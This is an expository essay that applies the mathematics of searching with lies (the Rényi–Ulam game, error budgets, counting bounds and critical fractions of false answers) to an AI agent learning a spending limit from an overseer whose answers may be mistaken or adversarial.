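# Learning safety boundaries when some overseer signals are wrong or adversarial

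## What is a safety boundary, and how can an overseer's signals about it go wrong?

A safety boundary separates what an AI system may do from what it may not. Designers can write some boundaries down in advance. Others depend on judgement, and the system has to learn them from an *overseer*, which is a person, group or other program whose signals indicate where the boundary lies. An overseer may answer a query about an action with "allowed" or "too far", or issue a *correction*, rejecting what the system proposes and pointing towards something better.

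Some of these signals will be false. Overseers get tired, misread requests and hold mistaken views, and occasionally an attacker gains control of the overseer's keyboard. The false signals look just like the true ones. Mathematicians have studied an abstract form of this problem for more than sixty years, as a guessing game against a player who may lie, and their vocabulary is useful here. A *lie* is any false signal, whether malicious or accidental. A *false permission* is a lie that marks forbidden behaviour as allowed, and a *false alarm* is a lie that marks permitted behaviour as forbidden.

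### Ten questions and one flipped answer

Suppose an agent buys things for its user and must learn the most it may spend on one purchase. There are 1,024 levels, from 0 to 1,023, which we can think of as dollars. Level 0 is always permitted, and if a level is permitted, so is every level below it. The boundary is the highest permitted level. The agent learns about it through *threshold questions*, each of which amounts to "is the boundary below this level?" *On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 2004) calls these cut or comparison questions.

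If the overseer's answers are truthful, the agent can find the boundary by bisection. It first asks about level 512. "Too far" leaves levels 0 to 511 and "allowed" leaves levels 512 to 1,023, so either answer halves the candidates. The agent then asks about the middle of the remaining range, and repeats this until one candidate is left. Ten answers are enough for 1,024 candidates. Nine would be too few, because nine two-way answers have only 512 possible combinations.

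Now suppose the true limit is 300 and only the overseer's first answer is false. The agent asks about 512 and is told "allowed". It rules out every level below 512, including the correct one, then asks about 768, 640, 576, 544, 528, 520, 516, 514 and 513. The overseer truthfully answers "too far" each time. The search ends at 512, so the agent will spend up to $212 more than its user permits.

A false alarm makes the agent settle on a limit that is too low. With the true limit at 700, a false "too far" at 512 sends the agent down to 256 and then up through 384, 448, 480, 496, 504, 508, 510 and 511. The overseer truthfully answers "allowed" to all of these, so the search ends at 511, which is 189 levels short. The agent doesn't overspend, but it is less useful to the user than the rules would permit.

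The nine true answers cannot outweigh the false one because they answer the wrong questions. Once the agent has wrongly accepted 512, it asks only about levels above 512. Any boundary from 0 to 511 produces the same nine replies, so they do not show where in that range the boundary lies. *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) builds a repair on this pattern. After a lie, every later truthful answer points the same way, and such a run is unusual when there has been no lie. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere and every answer is true, the chance that the last nine answers are all "too far" is 1 in 512. A questioner who watches for long runs can go back and check the answer just before the run began.

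Plain bisection includes no such check. Its ten answers can form 1,024 different records, and each record fits exactly one boundary, so no record can contradict itself. An overseer whose limit really was 512 would have given the same answers that misled the agent. The agent never asks a question whose answer it could already work out, which makes bisection fast but also unable to catch a lie. Catching lies takes extra questions. Twenty questions are enough to find a number up to a million if every answer is true, but 25 are needed if one answer may be false, a result that *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (2007) credits to the mathematician Andrzej Pelc.

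### Slips and sabotage

The earlier a lie comes, the more damage it can do. Flipping the answer to the *j*-th of the ten questions can move the result by at most 2^(10−*j*) levels, which is 512 on the first question and 1 on the last. The following table shows what happens, again with a limit of 300, if the overseer flips one answer and gives the other nine truthfully.

| Question | Level asked about | True answer | Where the search ends if this answer alone is false | Distance from 300 |
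|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | too far | 512 | 212 above |
| 2 | 256 | allowed | 255 | 45 below |
| 3 | 384 | too far | 384 | 84 above |
| 4 | 320 | too far | 320 | 20 above |
| 5 | 288 | allowed | 287 | 13 below |
| 6 | 304 | too far | 304 | 4 above |
| 7 | 296 | allowed | 295 | 5 below |
| 8 | 300 | allowed | 299 | 1 below |
| 9 | 302 | too far | 302 | 2 above |
| 10 | 301 | too far | 301 | 1 above |

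If an honest overseer gets one of the ten answers wrong, and each answer is equally likely to be the wrong one, the agent ends up off by about 39 levels on average. An adversary who also gives only one wrong answer, but knows that the agent is bisecting, will flip the first answer and put the agent off by 212 levels in the dangerous direction.

Much of the theory assumes an adversary even where nobody expects malice, because a method that works against the worst placement of lies also works against every other placement. In *The Interval Liar Game*, Doerr, Lengler and Steurer describe this worst-case view and also let the liar answer without choosing a secret number beforehand, as long as her answers stay consistent with some number. A real spending limit is fixed, but the same analysis applies because if two levels both fit the answers within the permitted number of lies, the agent has no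 grounds for preferring either.

An adversarial overseer has a serious advantage if it can see all the questions before answering, as Dhagat and colleagues show. In *adaptive questioning*, the agent chooses each question after hearing the previous answer, so the overseer must reply without knowing what comes next. In *batch questioning*, the agent submits all its questions at once, and a liar can read the whole list first. The liar finds the level that the agent checks least often, answers half of those checks one way and half the other, and answers everything else consistently. If the liar is allowed enough lies to cover half of those checks, the agent cannot rule out either of two neighbouring levels. Someone who tampers with a finished file of human preference judgements before a developer trains a language model on it is in roughly the same position as the batch liar.

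### Limits on lying

An overseer who can lie without limit can defeat any method, because the answers may have nothing to do with the boundary. Every guarantee therefore depends on an *error budget*, a limit the learner assumes in advance on how much the overseer lies. The budget can take several forms, which differ more than they first appear to.

The simplest assumption is that at most *k* answers are false, however many questions the agent asks. This limit becomes more favorable to the learner as the agent asks more questions, because *k* false answers are a much smaller share of a thousand answers than of twenty.

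Under a fractional budget, at most a fraction *r* of the answers may be false, so an agent that asks *Q* questions can receive up to *rQ* lies, rounded down. The liar can place them anywhere, including all at the start. A *prefix-bounded* budget limits how early the lies can come by requiring that at most *ri* of the first *i* answers are false, for every *i*.

In the running example, with ten questions and *r* at one tenth, the plain fractional budget permits one lie. The liar will use it on the first answer, making the agent miss by 212 levels. The prefix-bounded budget permits no lies until the tenth answer, so the liar can falsify only that one, and the agent misses by a single level. No prefix-bounded budget with a fraction below one allows a false first answer. This assumption is convenient for the learner, but it is a strong one to make about a real overseer, who may well be least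 reliable in the first few minutes.

The remaining two kinds of error are defined by how errors arise, with no limit on their number. Under *independent noise*, each answer is wrong with a fixed probability *p*, regardless of the others. *Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) uses this model alongside the bounded ones. The learner can no longer be certain of its result, only right with some probability. If one answer in ten is wrong on average, the chance that all ten answers of a plain bisection are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The obvious remedy is to ask the same question several times and go with the majority.

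That remedy depends on getting a fresh answer each time. A *persistent error* comes back unchanged whenever the agent repeats the question. Such errors have been studied in sorting, where a program puts items in order by comparing them in pairs. In the model of *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors* (2018), each comparison has a small probability of being wrong, and repeating it always gives the same result. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, point out that perfect sorting is then impossible. Their algorithm instead puts every item close to its proper place when the error probability is below one quarter.

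Persistent error seems to me the best description of a sincere misunderstanding, and human overseers have plenty of those.

An overseer who wrongly believes that company policy permits purchases of $512 will give the same wrong answer every time they are asked. The sorting results also depend on errors being independent across pairs, so that comparisons with other items provide new evidence. But an overseer who is wrong about $512 is very likely wrong about $511 and $513 in the same way, so asking about nearby amounts will help less than the sorting model suggests.

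### A theory about messages, borrowed for overseers

The theory behind these definitions comes from outside AI. Alfréd Rényi, a Hungarian mathematician, published the game with lies in 1961. Csiszár, in *Stochastics*, a history of Hungarian work on information theory, describes Rényi as fascinated by "twenty questions", his standard lecture illustration of the field's basic ideas. Rényi also began the systematic study of search, which he considered part of information theory. His version of the game stayed little known. In his 1976 autobiography, Stanisław Ulam raised the problem again, asking how many questions it takes to find a number up to a million if the person who chose it may lie once or twice. Doerr and colleagues note that for a long time most researchers cited Ulam as the inventor. It is now usually called the Rényi–Ulam game.

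Between those two dates, Elwyn Berlekamp approached the problem from engineering. *Block coding with noiseless feedback* (Berlekamp, 1964), his doctoral thesis at MIT, studies how to send messages over a line that corrupts some of what it carries, when a second, perfect line runs back to the sender. The blog post *Binary Search, the Ulam game and Coding Theory* explains why this is the same game. The secret number is the message, each yes-or-no answer is one transmitted bit, and a lie is a bit that the line has flipped. The return line shows the sender which bits arrived wrong, so the sender can take those errors into account when choosing what to send next. The questions never have to be sent, because the two sides can agree on a procedure beforehand. The receiver then only has to repeat each bit as it arrived, and the sender can work out the next question. Batch questioning corresponds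 to a line with no return channel, which is the setting of ordinary error-correcting codes.

Later authors had other uses in mind. In *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, Spencer and Winkler (1992) wanted to compute correctly from partly false information. *A Framework for Searching in Graphs in the Presence of Errors*, by Dereniowski, Tiegel and colleagues (2018), comes closest to machine learning. In it, a system shows a user a ranking or grouping of items, the user points out something wrong with it, and the lies represent the user's mistaken replies. Even there, the goal is to learn a preference or a classification, and no question is dangerous to ask.

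Applying the theory to overseers is therefore an analogy, and it holds only as far as its assumptions do. The running example assumes a single line on an ordered scale that doesn't move while the agent asks questions. Many real rules have no such order. For example, a purchase of $50 may be forbidden and one of $500 allowed, depending on what the agent is buying. The example also assumes that asking is harmless. Asking whether $768 would be too much takes a moment of the overseer's time, but an agent that learns by spending $768 and waiting for complaints has already done the damage. Finally, the rules of the game specify the error budget, but no overseer comes with a certified value of *k* or *r*.

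The assumption that errors are independent is especially doubtful, because real mistakes tend to cluster. Clustering can help a learner who knows about it. Doerr and colleagues consider lies that all fall within one stretch of *k* consecutive answers, as when a passing storm corrupts a radio signal, and find that the questioner needs only about *k* more questions than against a single lie. Less orderly dependence takes more questions. *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (Xu, 2026) allows errors that the past can fully determine, so a whole run of wrong answers may be certain once it begins. The only limit is on how much more likely any initial part of the error record can be than under independence. If that limit is tight enough, a search that keeps checking its position and backing up still reaches the right answer with whatever reliability the user demands. At the loosest limit for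 which Xu proves this, though, the bound on the expected number of questions grows with the cube of the search's depth, rather than in proportion to the depth as it would with independent errors.

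## How many extra questions does a known number of false answers cost?

If the agent knows that the overseer will lie at most *k* times, it can still find the boundary with certainty, but it has to ask more questions. Without lies, finding one level among *n* takes log *n* questions (logarithms here are to base 2, so log 1,024 is 10). The extra questions due to lies are those beyond log *n*.

### Asking everything several times

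The agent can keep plain bisection and ask each question 2*k* + 1 times. At most *k* of those answers can be false, so the majority is always right. The whole search takes (2*k* + 1) log *n* questions. For 1,024 levels, that is 30 questions with at most one false answer and 70 with at most three. Dagan and colleagues call this the first approach that comes to mind, then improve on it.

The agent can avoid some of this repetition by stopping once *k* + 1 answers to the same question agree, since they can't all be false. Each of the ten questions then needs *k* + 1 true answers, and the overseer can add at most *k* false ones over the whole search, which brings the totals down to 21 and 43. The number of answers needed still grows as (*k* + 1) log *n*, because the agent guards against *k* false answers on every question, even though the overseer can give only *k* in the whole search.

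Repetition also fails against persistent errors, because a single misunderstanding then comes back 2*k* + 1 times and breaks a budget of *k* lies.

### Keeping a tally for every level

A better method lets the agent continue without settling whether each answer is true. For every level, the agent keeps a tally of how many answers would have to be false if that level were the boundary. Each answer adds one to the tally of every level it contradicts. The agent drops a level when its tally exceeds *k*, and stops when one level remains. In the earlier example, where the limit was 300 and the overseer falsely allowed 512, the false answer adds one to the tallies of levels 0 to 511. An agent that allows for one lie keeps those levels as candidates, whereas plain bisection would discard them all.

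A counting argument, which goes back to Berlekamp, limits how fast any such search can be. Fix the agent's method and let it ask *q* questions. A choice of true boundary, together with a choice of which answers are false, determines the complete record of *q* answers. For the same boundary, two different placements of lies always produce different records: at the first point where the placements differ, the agent asks the same question and gets opposite answers. Two different boundaries must never produce the same record, or the agent could not tell them apart. So every combination of a boundary and a placement of lies needs a record of its own, and there are only 2^*q* records. Writing C(*q*, *i*) for the number of ways to choose *i* answers out of *q*, this gives the counting bound:

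*n* × [C(*q*, 0) + C(*q*, 1) + … + C(*q*, *k*)] ≤ 2^*q*

With one possible lie, the bracket is *q* + 1, since the lie can fall on any of the *q* answers or on none. For 1,024 levels, the agent then needs at least 14 questions. Thirteen would require 1,024 × 14 = 14,336 records when only 8,192 exist, while 14 require 15,360 and provide 16,384. With three possible lies, the agent needs at least 21 questions. Twenty allow 1,351 placements of the lies for each level but provide only 1,024 records per level, while 21 allow 1,562 placements and provide 2,048 records. Ulam's game with a million numbers needs 25 questions for the same reason, since 24 would require 25 million records and only about 16.8 million exist.

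The bound also gives a rough estimate of how many questions each lie adds. When *k* is small, the agent asks not many more than log *n* questions, and identifying one false answer among log *n* takes about log log *n* bits of information. The total is therefore roughly log *n* + *k* log log *n* questions. Each lie adds about 3.3 questions for 1,024 levels and about 4.3 for a million, whereas repetition multiplied the length of the whole search.

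### Chips on a board

The counting bound rules out 13 questions for one lie but does not prove that 14 are enough. Joel Spencer describes the problem as a board game, which makes it easier to see when the bound can be met. The board has positions 0 to *k*, and each level has one chip, which starts at position 0. For each question, the agent picks a set of chips and asks whether the boundary is one of their levels. Every chip that the answer contradicts moves one position to the right, so a chip's position is its level's tally. Chips that move past position *k* leave the board. The agent wins if exactly one chip remains after the last question.

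Splitting the chips into two equal groups isn't always best, because a chip at position 0 can survive more contradictions than a chip at position *k*. Berlekamp accounts for this by giving a chip at position *j*, with *t* questions left, a weight equal to the number of ways to place at most *k* − *j* lies among *t* answers. For any question, the weights of the two possible resulting boards add up to the weight of the current board, which *The Renyi-Ulam pathological liar game with a fixed number of lies* calls conservation of weight. An adversarial overseer can therefore always give an answer that keeps at least half of the weight. Each remaining chip weighs 1 after the last question, so if the starting weight is above 2^*q*, the overseer can ensure that more than one chip is left.

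That proves the counting bound a second time and also gives the agent a strategy, which is to choose each question so that the two possible answers leave equal weights.

*A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* gives a strategy that finds the boundary among 1,024 levels in 14 questions when the overseer may lie once. The agent writes the levels as ten-digit binary numbers and asks about each digit in turn. After ten answers, one level fits them all, and ten others, each differing from it in one digit, fit all but one. With four questions left, the agent asks whether the boundary is in a group containing the fully consistent level and four of the other ten. If the answer is no, seven levels remain, and each implies that the overseer has already lied. The remaining answers must then be true, so the agent can find the boundary with three questions of ordinary bisection. If the answer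 is yes, the fully consistent level and the four others in the group remain, and the agent repeats the step with a smaller group.

An even split isn't always possible. With five levels, one lie and five questions, the counting bound is satisfied, since 5 × 6 = 30 is below 32, but the agent can't divide five chips equally. If it asks about two chips and hears "no", three stay at position 0 and two move to position 1. With four questions left, the chips at position 0 weigh 5 each and the others weigh 1, for a total of 17, which exceeds the limit of 16. Asking about one chip, or none, lets the overseer leave even more weight. Five levels therefore need six questions.

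Such failures are rare when *n* is large. Spencer proved that for a fixed *k* and enough questions, the largest number of candidates the agent can handle falls short of the counting bound by at most a constant. This is possible because each chip at the last position weighs only 1, so the agent can use those chips to balance a split that the heavier chips have left uneven. A game with many candidates soon produces plenty of these light chips.

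Cicalese and Rossi (2017) note in *On the Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game* that when *n* is a power of two, the agent can match the counting bound exactly in all but finitely many cases for each *k*. *List Decoding Bounds for Binary Codes with Noiseless Feedback* (2024) cites separate papers that determined the optimal strategies for one, two and three lies.

When only one answer can be false, the agent can choose all its questions in advance. Krieger (2012), in *Ulam's Game and Error Correcting Codes*, presents a method by Ivan Niven that does this with a Hamming code, a standard way of adding check digits to a message. For 1,024 levels, the agent asks ten questions to get the binary digits and four about whether the sum of certain digits is odd or even. The combination of checks that fail identifies the false answer. The total is again 14, so a liar gains nothing in this case by reading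 the whole list beforehand. When *n* is not a power of two, the method needs at most one question more than the best adaptive search.

### Staying with questions an overseer can answer

Both 14-question methods include questions that an overseer may be unable to answer. For example, a question about the last binary digit amounts to "is your limit an odd number of dollars?" Someone who can judge whether a $700 purchase is too much may not know. Threshold questions are far more natural, and they are the only kind an agent can ask by proposing an action and seeing whether the overseer objects.

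Restricting the agent to threshold questions adds few questions. Cicalese and Rossi report that threshold questions don't always reach the counting bound, even for one lie. Questions about a single interval ("is the limit between these two amounts?") are enough to reach it for one lie when *n* is a large power of two. Questions about two intervals are enough for two lies, and Cicalese and Rossi themselves prove that questions about four intervals are enough for three.

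When the agent can ask only threshold questions, it never needs more than *k* questions beyond the counting bound. This standard result dates from around 1980 and appears in *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures*, by Rivest, Meyer and colleagues. The proof first replaces the separate levels with a continuous line from 0 to 1, where a threshold question can always split the weight exactly in half because the weights on the two sides change smoothly as the threshold moves. After *q* questions, the part of the line that could still contain the boundary has shrunk to the best length that any yes-or-no questions could guarantee. This part may consist of several separate pieces, but at most *k* further threshold questions reduce it to one piece.

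In the following table, the agent applies the same weight-splitting rule to the 1,024 levels. The true limit is 300, the overseer falsely allows 512 at the start, and the agent plans for 14 questions and at most one lie. Each time, it asks about the level whose two possible answers would leave weights closest to equal.

| Question | Level asked about | Answer | Levels implying no lie so far | Levels implying one lie |
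|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | allowed (false) | 512 | 512 |
| 2 | 747 | too far | 235 | 789 |
| 3 | 619 | too far | 107 | 640 |
| 4 | 546 | too far | 34 | 585 |
| 5 | 446 | too far | 0 | 480 |

For its second question, plain bisection would have asked about level 768. The weighted search asks about 747, slightly closer to the half that the first answer made doubtful. By the fifth question, only 34 levels are still consistent with every answer, and the 512 doubtful levels below them now outweigh them. The best split is therefore at 446, in the region that plain bisection had abandoned, so the agent needs no separate rule for when to doubt an earlier answer. The answer "too far" contradicts the first answer, so one of the two must be false. Each of the 480 remaining levels now implies exactly one false answer, so all later answers must be true, and nine questions of ordinary bisection are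 enough to find 300.

The search also never repeats the question about 512. If the overseer has a fixed mistaken belief about that amount but is right about the others, this search still succeeds, whereas repeating each question fails. If the overseer is wrong about every amount from 301 to 512, all the answers will be consistent with a limit of 512, and no choice of questions will help.

The table below compares the totals for 1,024 levels. The last column is the guarantee from Rivest and colleagues, and the true minimum for threshold questions lies between that guarantee and the counting bound.

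| Possible lies | Asking each question 2*k* + 1 times | Counting bound | Enough with threshold questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 14 | 15 |
| 2 | 50 | 18 | 20 |
| 3 | 70 | 21 | 24 |
| 5 | 110 | 27 | 32 |
| 10 | 210 | 41 | 51 |

Knowing that the overseer errs in only one direction, for instance by giving false alarms but never false permissions, does not greatly reduce the number of questions the search needs. Rivest and colleagues prove that this number still grows as log *n* + *k* log log *n*, up to a remainder of order *k* log *k*. If the agent may ask about any set of levels, knowing the direction of the errors saves only about one question per possible lie, at least when *k* is fixed and the search is long.

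### When the number of lies is large

The usual statement of the 1980 result is that the agent needs log *n* + *k* log log *n* + O(*k* log *k*) questions, where O(*k* log *k*) stands for a term no larger than some constant times *k* log *k*. Geissmann and colleagues call this tight, and it describes the number of questions well when there are few lies. When there are many, the last term becomes large and the formula overstates the number needed. If *k* is about as large as log *n*, the formula gives a total of order log *n* × log log *n*, although a constant multiple of log *n* is enough.

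Long (1992), in *Sorting and Searching With a Faulty Comparison Oracle*, found the better estimate without changing the algorithm. A given level survives if at most *k* of the *q* answers contradict it. If the overseer answered by tossing a fair coin, the probability of this would equal that of getting at most *k* heads in *q* tosses. The counting bound is equivalent to requiring that, on average, at most one of the *n* levels survives these random answers. This holds when *q* is at least 4*k* and at least 8 ln *n*, because each level then survives with probability at most 1/*n*. Long adds the *k* questions that threshold searches may need at the end and gets a maximum of 8 ln *n* + 5*k* + 1 questions, or O(log *n* + *k*).

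So each additional lie adds at most a constant number of questions, however many levels the scale has. Long also shows that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, since any search must use more than about log *n* + *k* questions. The upper bound is loose. For 1,024 levels and one lie it allows 61 questions, but the exact formula of Rivest and colleagues shows that 15 are enough.

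*Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) rederives the O(log *n* + *k*) bound for a seller searching for the highest price that buyers will accept. The paper notes that the method works only if the searcher knows *k* in advance. The weights depend on *k* from the first question, so an agent that assumes one lie but receives two may discard the correct level.

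### When some limits are likelier than others

All these counts treat the 1,024 levels as equally plausible, but a real agent would usually know more. Users tend to pick round numbers, and few would let software spend $1,000 without asking. Dagan and colleagues work out how many questions such knowledge saves. They measure the average number of questions, whereas the earlier results concern the worst case.

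Suppose level *x* has probability μ(*x*). If every answer is true, an agent needs about H(μ) questions on average, where H(μ) is the entropy, the average of log 1/μ(*x*). If up to *k* answers are false, it needs about H(μ) + *k* H₂(μ) questions on average, where H₂(μ) is the average of log log 1/μ(*x*). When all *n* levels are equally likely, this is again log *n* + *k* log log *n*.

For example, suppose that $50, $100, $200 and $500 each have a probability of one eighth and the other 1,020 levels share the remaining half equally. H(μ) is then about 7.0 and H₂(μ) about 2.5. With one possible lie, the two main terms add up to about 9.5 questions, against 13.3 for equally likely levels. Both figures leave out smaller terms that are not negligible for a scale this short, so they show only roughly how many questions the agent saves.

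The algorithm bisects probability, whereas the earlier ones bisected levels. It gives each level a segment of a line, with a length that matches the level's probability, and each threshold question cuts the current stretch of line in half. It detects a false answer by the run of one-sided answers that follows. After the *d*-th question, it waits for roughly log *d* more answers. If they all point the opposite way from the *d*-th answer, it goes back, asks the *d*-th question once more and continues from there. It accepts an answer as final once the same question has received it *k* + 1 times.

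A false answer wastes the questions asked before the agent notices it, and noticing takes about log *d* questions. If the agent waited less, it would too often suspect true answers, since short runs also occur when every answer is true. A level with probability μ(*x*) is about log 1/μ(*x*) questions deep, so each false answer wastes about log log 1/μ(*x*) questions, which gives the second term of the formula. No method can avoid this waste, because a successful search reveals which answers were false as well as where the boundary is, and it takes questions to collect that information.

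If the agent's beliefs about likely limits are wrong, the search takes longer but its result is just as reliable, because the algorithm still finds the correct level no matter where the overseer places up to *k* lies. If the agent in the example favours the four round numbers when all 1,024 levels are in fact equally likely, the main effect is about one extra question on average. The algorithm also needs fewer questions when the overseer tells fewer than *k* lies. The log log term then depends on the number of lies actually told, and *k* affects only a smaller term, which comes mostly from the final checks.

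## What fraction of false answers makes the boundary impossible to find?

A fixed number of lies only lengthens the search, but a fixed share of lies is harder to overcome because each extra question also allows the overseer more lies. Past a certain share, no method can find the boundary, however many questions the agent asks. Spencer and Winkler worked out this critical share for an agent that may ask any yes-or-no question, and found that it depends on the rules of questioning. The table follows Dhagat and colleagues' exact statement of the result, with *n* for the number of levels and *Q* for the number of questions.

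| Rules | Critical fraction | Below it | At or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch questioning, at most *rQ* lies in total | 1/4 | order log *n* questions | order *n* questions at exactly 1/4; above that, the liar wins if there are enough levels |
| Adaptive questioning, at most *rQ* lies in total | 1/3 | order log *n* questions | the liar wins with five or more levels |
| Adaptive questioning, prefix-bounded budget | 1/2 | order log *n* questions | the liar wins with three or more levels |

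### A quarter: two levels with similar answers

If the agent fixes its questions in advance, each level has its own string of *Q* true answers. Suppose the strings of two levels differ in *d* places. A liar who knows the questions can split those *d* answers evenly between the two levels, so that about *d*/2 of the answers are lies whichever level is correct. To be safe, the agent needs every pair of levels to differ in more than 2*rQ* answers.

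The Plotkin bound, a counting argument from coding theory, shows that a large set of levels can't all differ by that much. If *m* of the *n* levels call for a "yes" to a question, that question separates *m*(*n* − *m*) pairs of levels, which is at most *n*²/4. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a question separates at most a fraction *n*/(2(*n* − 1)) of them, slightly more than half when *n* is large. On average, then, two levels differ in at most that fraction of the answers, and at least one pair differs in no more than the average. The liar can make that pair indistinguishable by falsifying half of the answers on which the two levels differ, which is at most about a quarter of all answers when *n* is large. With six levels, each question separates at most 9 of the 15 pairs, so among 100 answers some pair differs in 60 or fewer, and 30 lies are enough to make those two levels indistinguishable.

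When fewer than a quarter of the answers are false, the agent can use random questions. For each question, it tosses a coin for every level and asks whether the boundary is among the levels that came up heads. Any two levels then differ in about half of the answers, and the chance that a given pair differs in too few shrinks exponentially as *Q* grows. At *r* = 0.1, by Hoeffding's inequality, some list of 74 questions separates all 1,024 levels well enough. However, hardly any overseer could answer these questions, because each one asks whether their limit is among 500 or so scattered amounts.

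### A third: three levels kept in play

An agent that chooses its questions adaptively can focus on whichever two levels are still in contention, so the liar needs a third in reserve. *List Decoding Bounds for Binary Codes with Noiseless Feedback* describes the liar's strategy, using a version of an argument from Berlekamp's thesis.

The liar picks three levels and tallies the answers that contradict each one. Every question puts at least two of the three levels on the same side, and the liar gives the answer that contradicts the smaller group, so the sum of the tallies grows by at most one per question. Once the second-lowest tally reaches *Q*/3, she gives only answers that fit the level with that tally, so it stops growing.

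After the switch, every remaining answer may contradict the level with the lowest tally, but that tally stays within the budget. If the switch comes after *T* questions with the lowest tally at *a*, the other two tallies are at least *Q*/3 each and all three add up to at most *T*, so *a* is at most *T* − 2*Q*/3. Even if all *Q* − *T* remaining answers contradict that level, its tally ends no higher than *Q*/3. Two levels then finish within the budget. The same is true if the switch never comes, because the two lowest tallies stay below *Q*/3 throughout.

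A small case with nine questions and three lies illustrates the strategy. The possible limits are $200, $300 and $400, and the agent starts by alternating between questions about $300 and $400. The overseer answers "allowed" to $300 and "too far" to $400, three times each. All six answers fit a limit of $300, while a limit of $200 or $400 would make three of them false. The agent then spends its last three questions on $300 and hears "too far" each time. The three early answers about $300 are false if the limit is $200, and the three late ones are false if it is $300. Either way the overseer lied exactly three times, so the agent can't tell which of the two limits is correct.

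The theorem applies only to five or more levels because the number of allowed lies is rounded down. With two questions and *r* = 1/3, the overseer may not lie at all, and two true answers are enough to distinguish four levels.

For any fraction below a third, Spencer and Winkler give the agent a simple method for choosing questions. It ranks the levels by tally, lowest first, and asks whether the boundary is among the odd-numbered ones, so that either answer contradicts every second level in the ranking. *Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback* (Gupta, Guruswami and Zhang, 2022) explains why this works. After a delay at the start, the sum of the three lowest tallies grows by at least about one per question. By the end it is at least about *Q*, so the third-lowest tally must have passed the budget. If this happens at question *T*, the other two tallies then add up to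 at least about *T* − *Q*/3. Those two levels are next to each other in the ranking, so each further question contradicts exactly one of them, and their final tallies add up to at least about 2*Q*/3. For *r* below a third, they can't both be within the budget.

Little of this advantage depends on choosing every question separately. Gupta and colleagues prove that the agent can tolerate any fixed fraction of false answers below a third using a fixed number of batches, regardless of how many levels there are. The total number of questions grows only by a constant factor, but the number of batches has to increase as the fraction approaches a third. It may therefore still be worth consulting an overseer in rounds, even if they can look at a list of questions only a few times. The same paper shows that missing answers do far less damage than false ones. A batch still works if up to half of its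 answers are missing, and adaptive questioning works if any fraction short of all of them is missing.

The agent can also tolerate a larger fraction of false answers if it only has to narrow the boundary to a shortlist. *List Decoding Bounds for Binary Codes with Noiseless Feedback* proves that with a shortlist of two candidates, the agent can tolerate any fraction below 3/7, or about 43 per cent, using the same odd-and-even questions. This is useful for a spending limit because the lower candidate is always safe to act on, though it may be stricter than the user intended. Longer shortlists raise the tolerable fraction further, but never to one half.

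### A half: no lying on credit

Both the total budget and the prefix-bounded budget let an overseer save its lies for the end. With *r* = 0.3, an overseer who has given 70 true answers may falsify the next 30 under either rule. The total budget also lets the overseer lie early, even if its lies then exceed a fraction *r* of the answers given so far. The liar's strategy at one third depends on being able to lie early or late, because the agent must be unable to tell whether the overseer has already told its lies or will tell them later.

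In the nine-question example, if the limit is 200, the first answer was a lie. Under the total budget, the agent has to keep 200 as a candidate, and the overseer can make it plausible again with three late answers. Under a prefix-bounded budget of one third, the first two answers must be true. Those answers, "allowed" at 300 and "too far" at 400, are enough to identify the limit, so the agent stops before the overseer can use the lies it saved.

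If up to half of the answers can be false, an adversarial overseer can keep the agent from finding the boundary, even without credit. Suppose the boundary could be at any of three levels. The first answer has to be true, but an overseer that has not yet settled on a boundary can give whichever answer leaves at least two levels possible. After that, whenever a question separates those two levels, the overseer alternates between contradicting one and contradicting the other. After *i* answers, neither level has been contradicted more than *i*/2 times, rounded down, so both remain possible however many questions the agent asks.

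Below one half this fails. Suppose two levels remain and the agent asks only questions that separate them. Each answer adds one to the sum of their tallies, while the sum of their two allowances grows by only 2*r* per question. Since 2*r* is less than one, one of the levels must eventually exceed its allowance. (Independent random errors have the same ceiling of one half.)

When there are many levels, the agent needs a faster way to narrow them to a few. Aslam and Dhagat's *Searching in the Presence of Linearly Bounded Errors* proves that order log *n* arbitrary questions are enough for every *r* below one half, using a search with three stages. In the first, each question asks whether the boundary is in a set containing about half of the levels at every tally. The tallies then spread out like the numbers of heads in repeated coin tosses, so few levels stay within the budget of contradictions.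 After log *n*/(1 − H(*r*)) questions, where H(*r*) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *r*, only about log *n* levels are left. At *r* = 0.4, this stage takes about 344 questions for 1,024 levels. Next, the agent switches to the odd-and-even ranking, which cuts the candidates to at most 4/(1 − 2*r*), or 20 at *r* = 0.4. Finally, it bisects the remaining candidates, repeating each question until the count of one answer exceeds the allowance for false answers.

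An agent that doesn't know the highest possible level can ask whether the boundary is below 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, squaring the number each time, until it has a ceiling. For a boundary at *n*, the ceiling is at most about *n*², so the search that follows still takes order log *n* questions. A prefix-bounded budget suits this open-ended search because, as Dereniowski and colleagues note, the number of questions doesn't have to be fixed at the start. A total budget of *rQ* is undefined until *Q* is chosen.

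### Threshold questions asked one at a time

In these results, the agent may ask about any set of levels. Dhagat and colleagues show that the critical fraction in adaptive questioning is still one third when the agent may ask only threshold questions. They begin with an easier kind, *tree questions*, which ask whether the boundary lies in a given block produced by repeatedly halving the range, such as "Is the limit between 512 and 767?"

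The agent keeps a chain of trusted "yes" answers, each placing the boundary in one half of the previous block. It asks whether the boundary is in the left half of the current block and, if the answer is "no", asks about the right half. A "yes" to either question joins the chain. Two "no" answers contradict the trusted answer that led to this block, so at least one of the three must be false. The agent discards all three and returns to the previous, larger block. Once the block has shrunk to a single level, the agent keeps asking about that level, adding each "yes" to the chain and discarding each "no" along with the latest "yes".

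When the agent discards a "yes" about a right half, it must keep the earlier "no" about the left half and ask again only about the right half, a detail that Dhagat and colleagues leave out of their description. If it discarded the "no" as well, an overseer could stall the search forever with one lie in every four answers.

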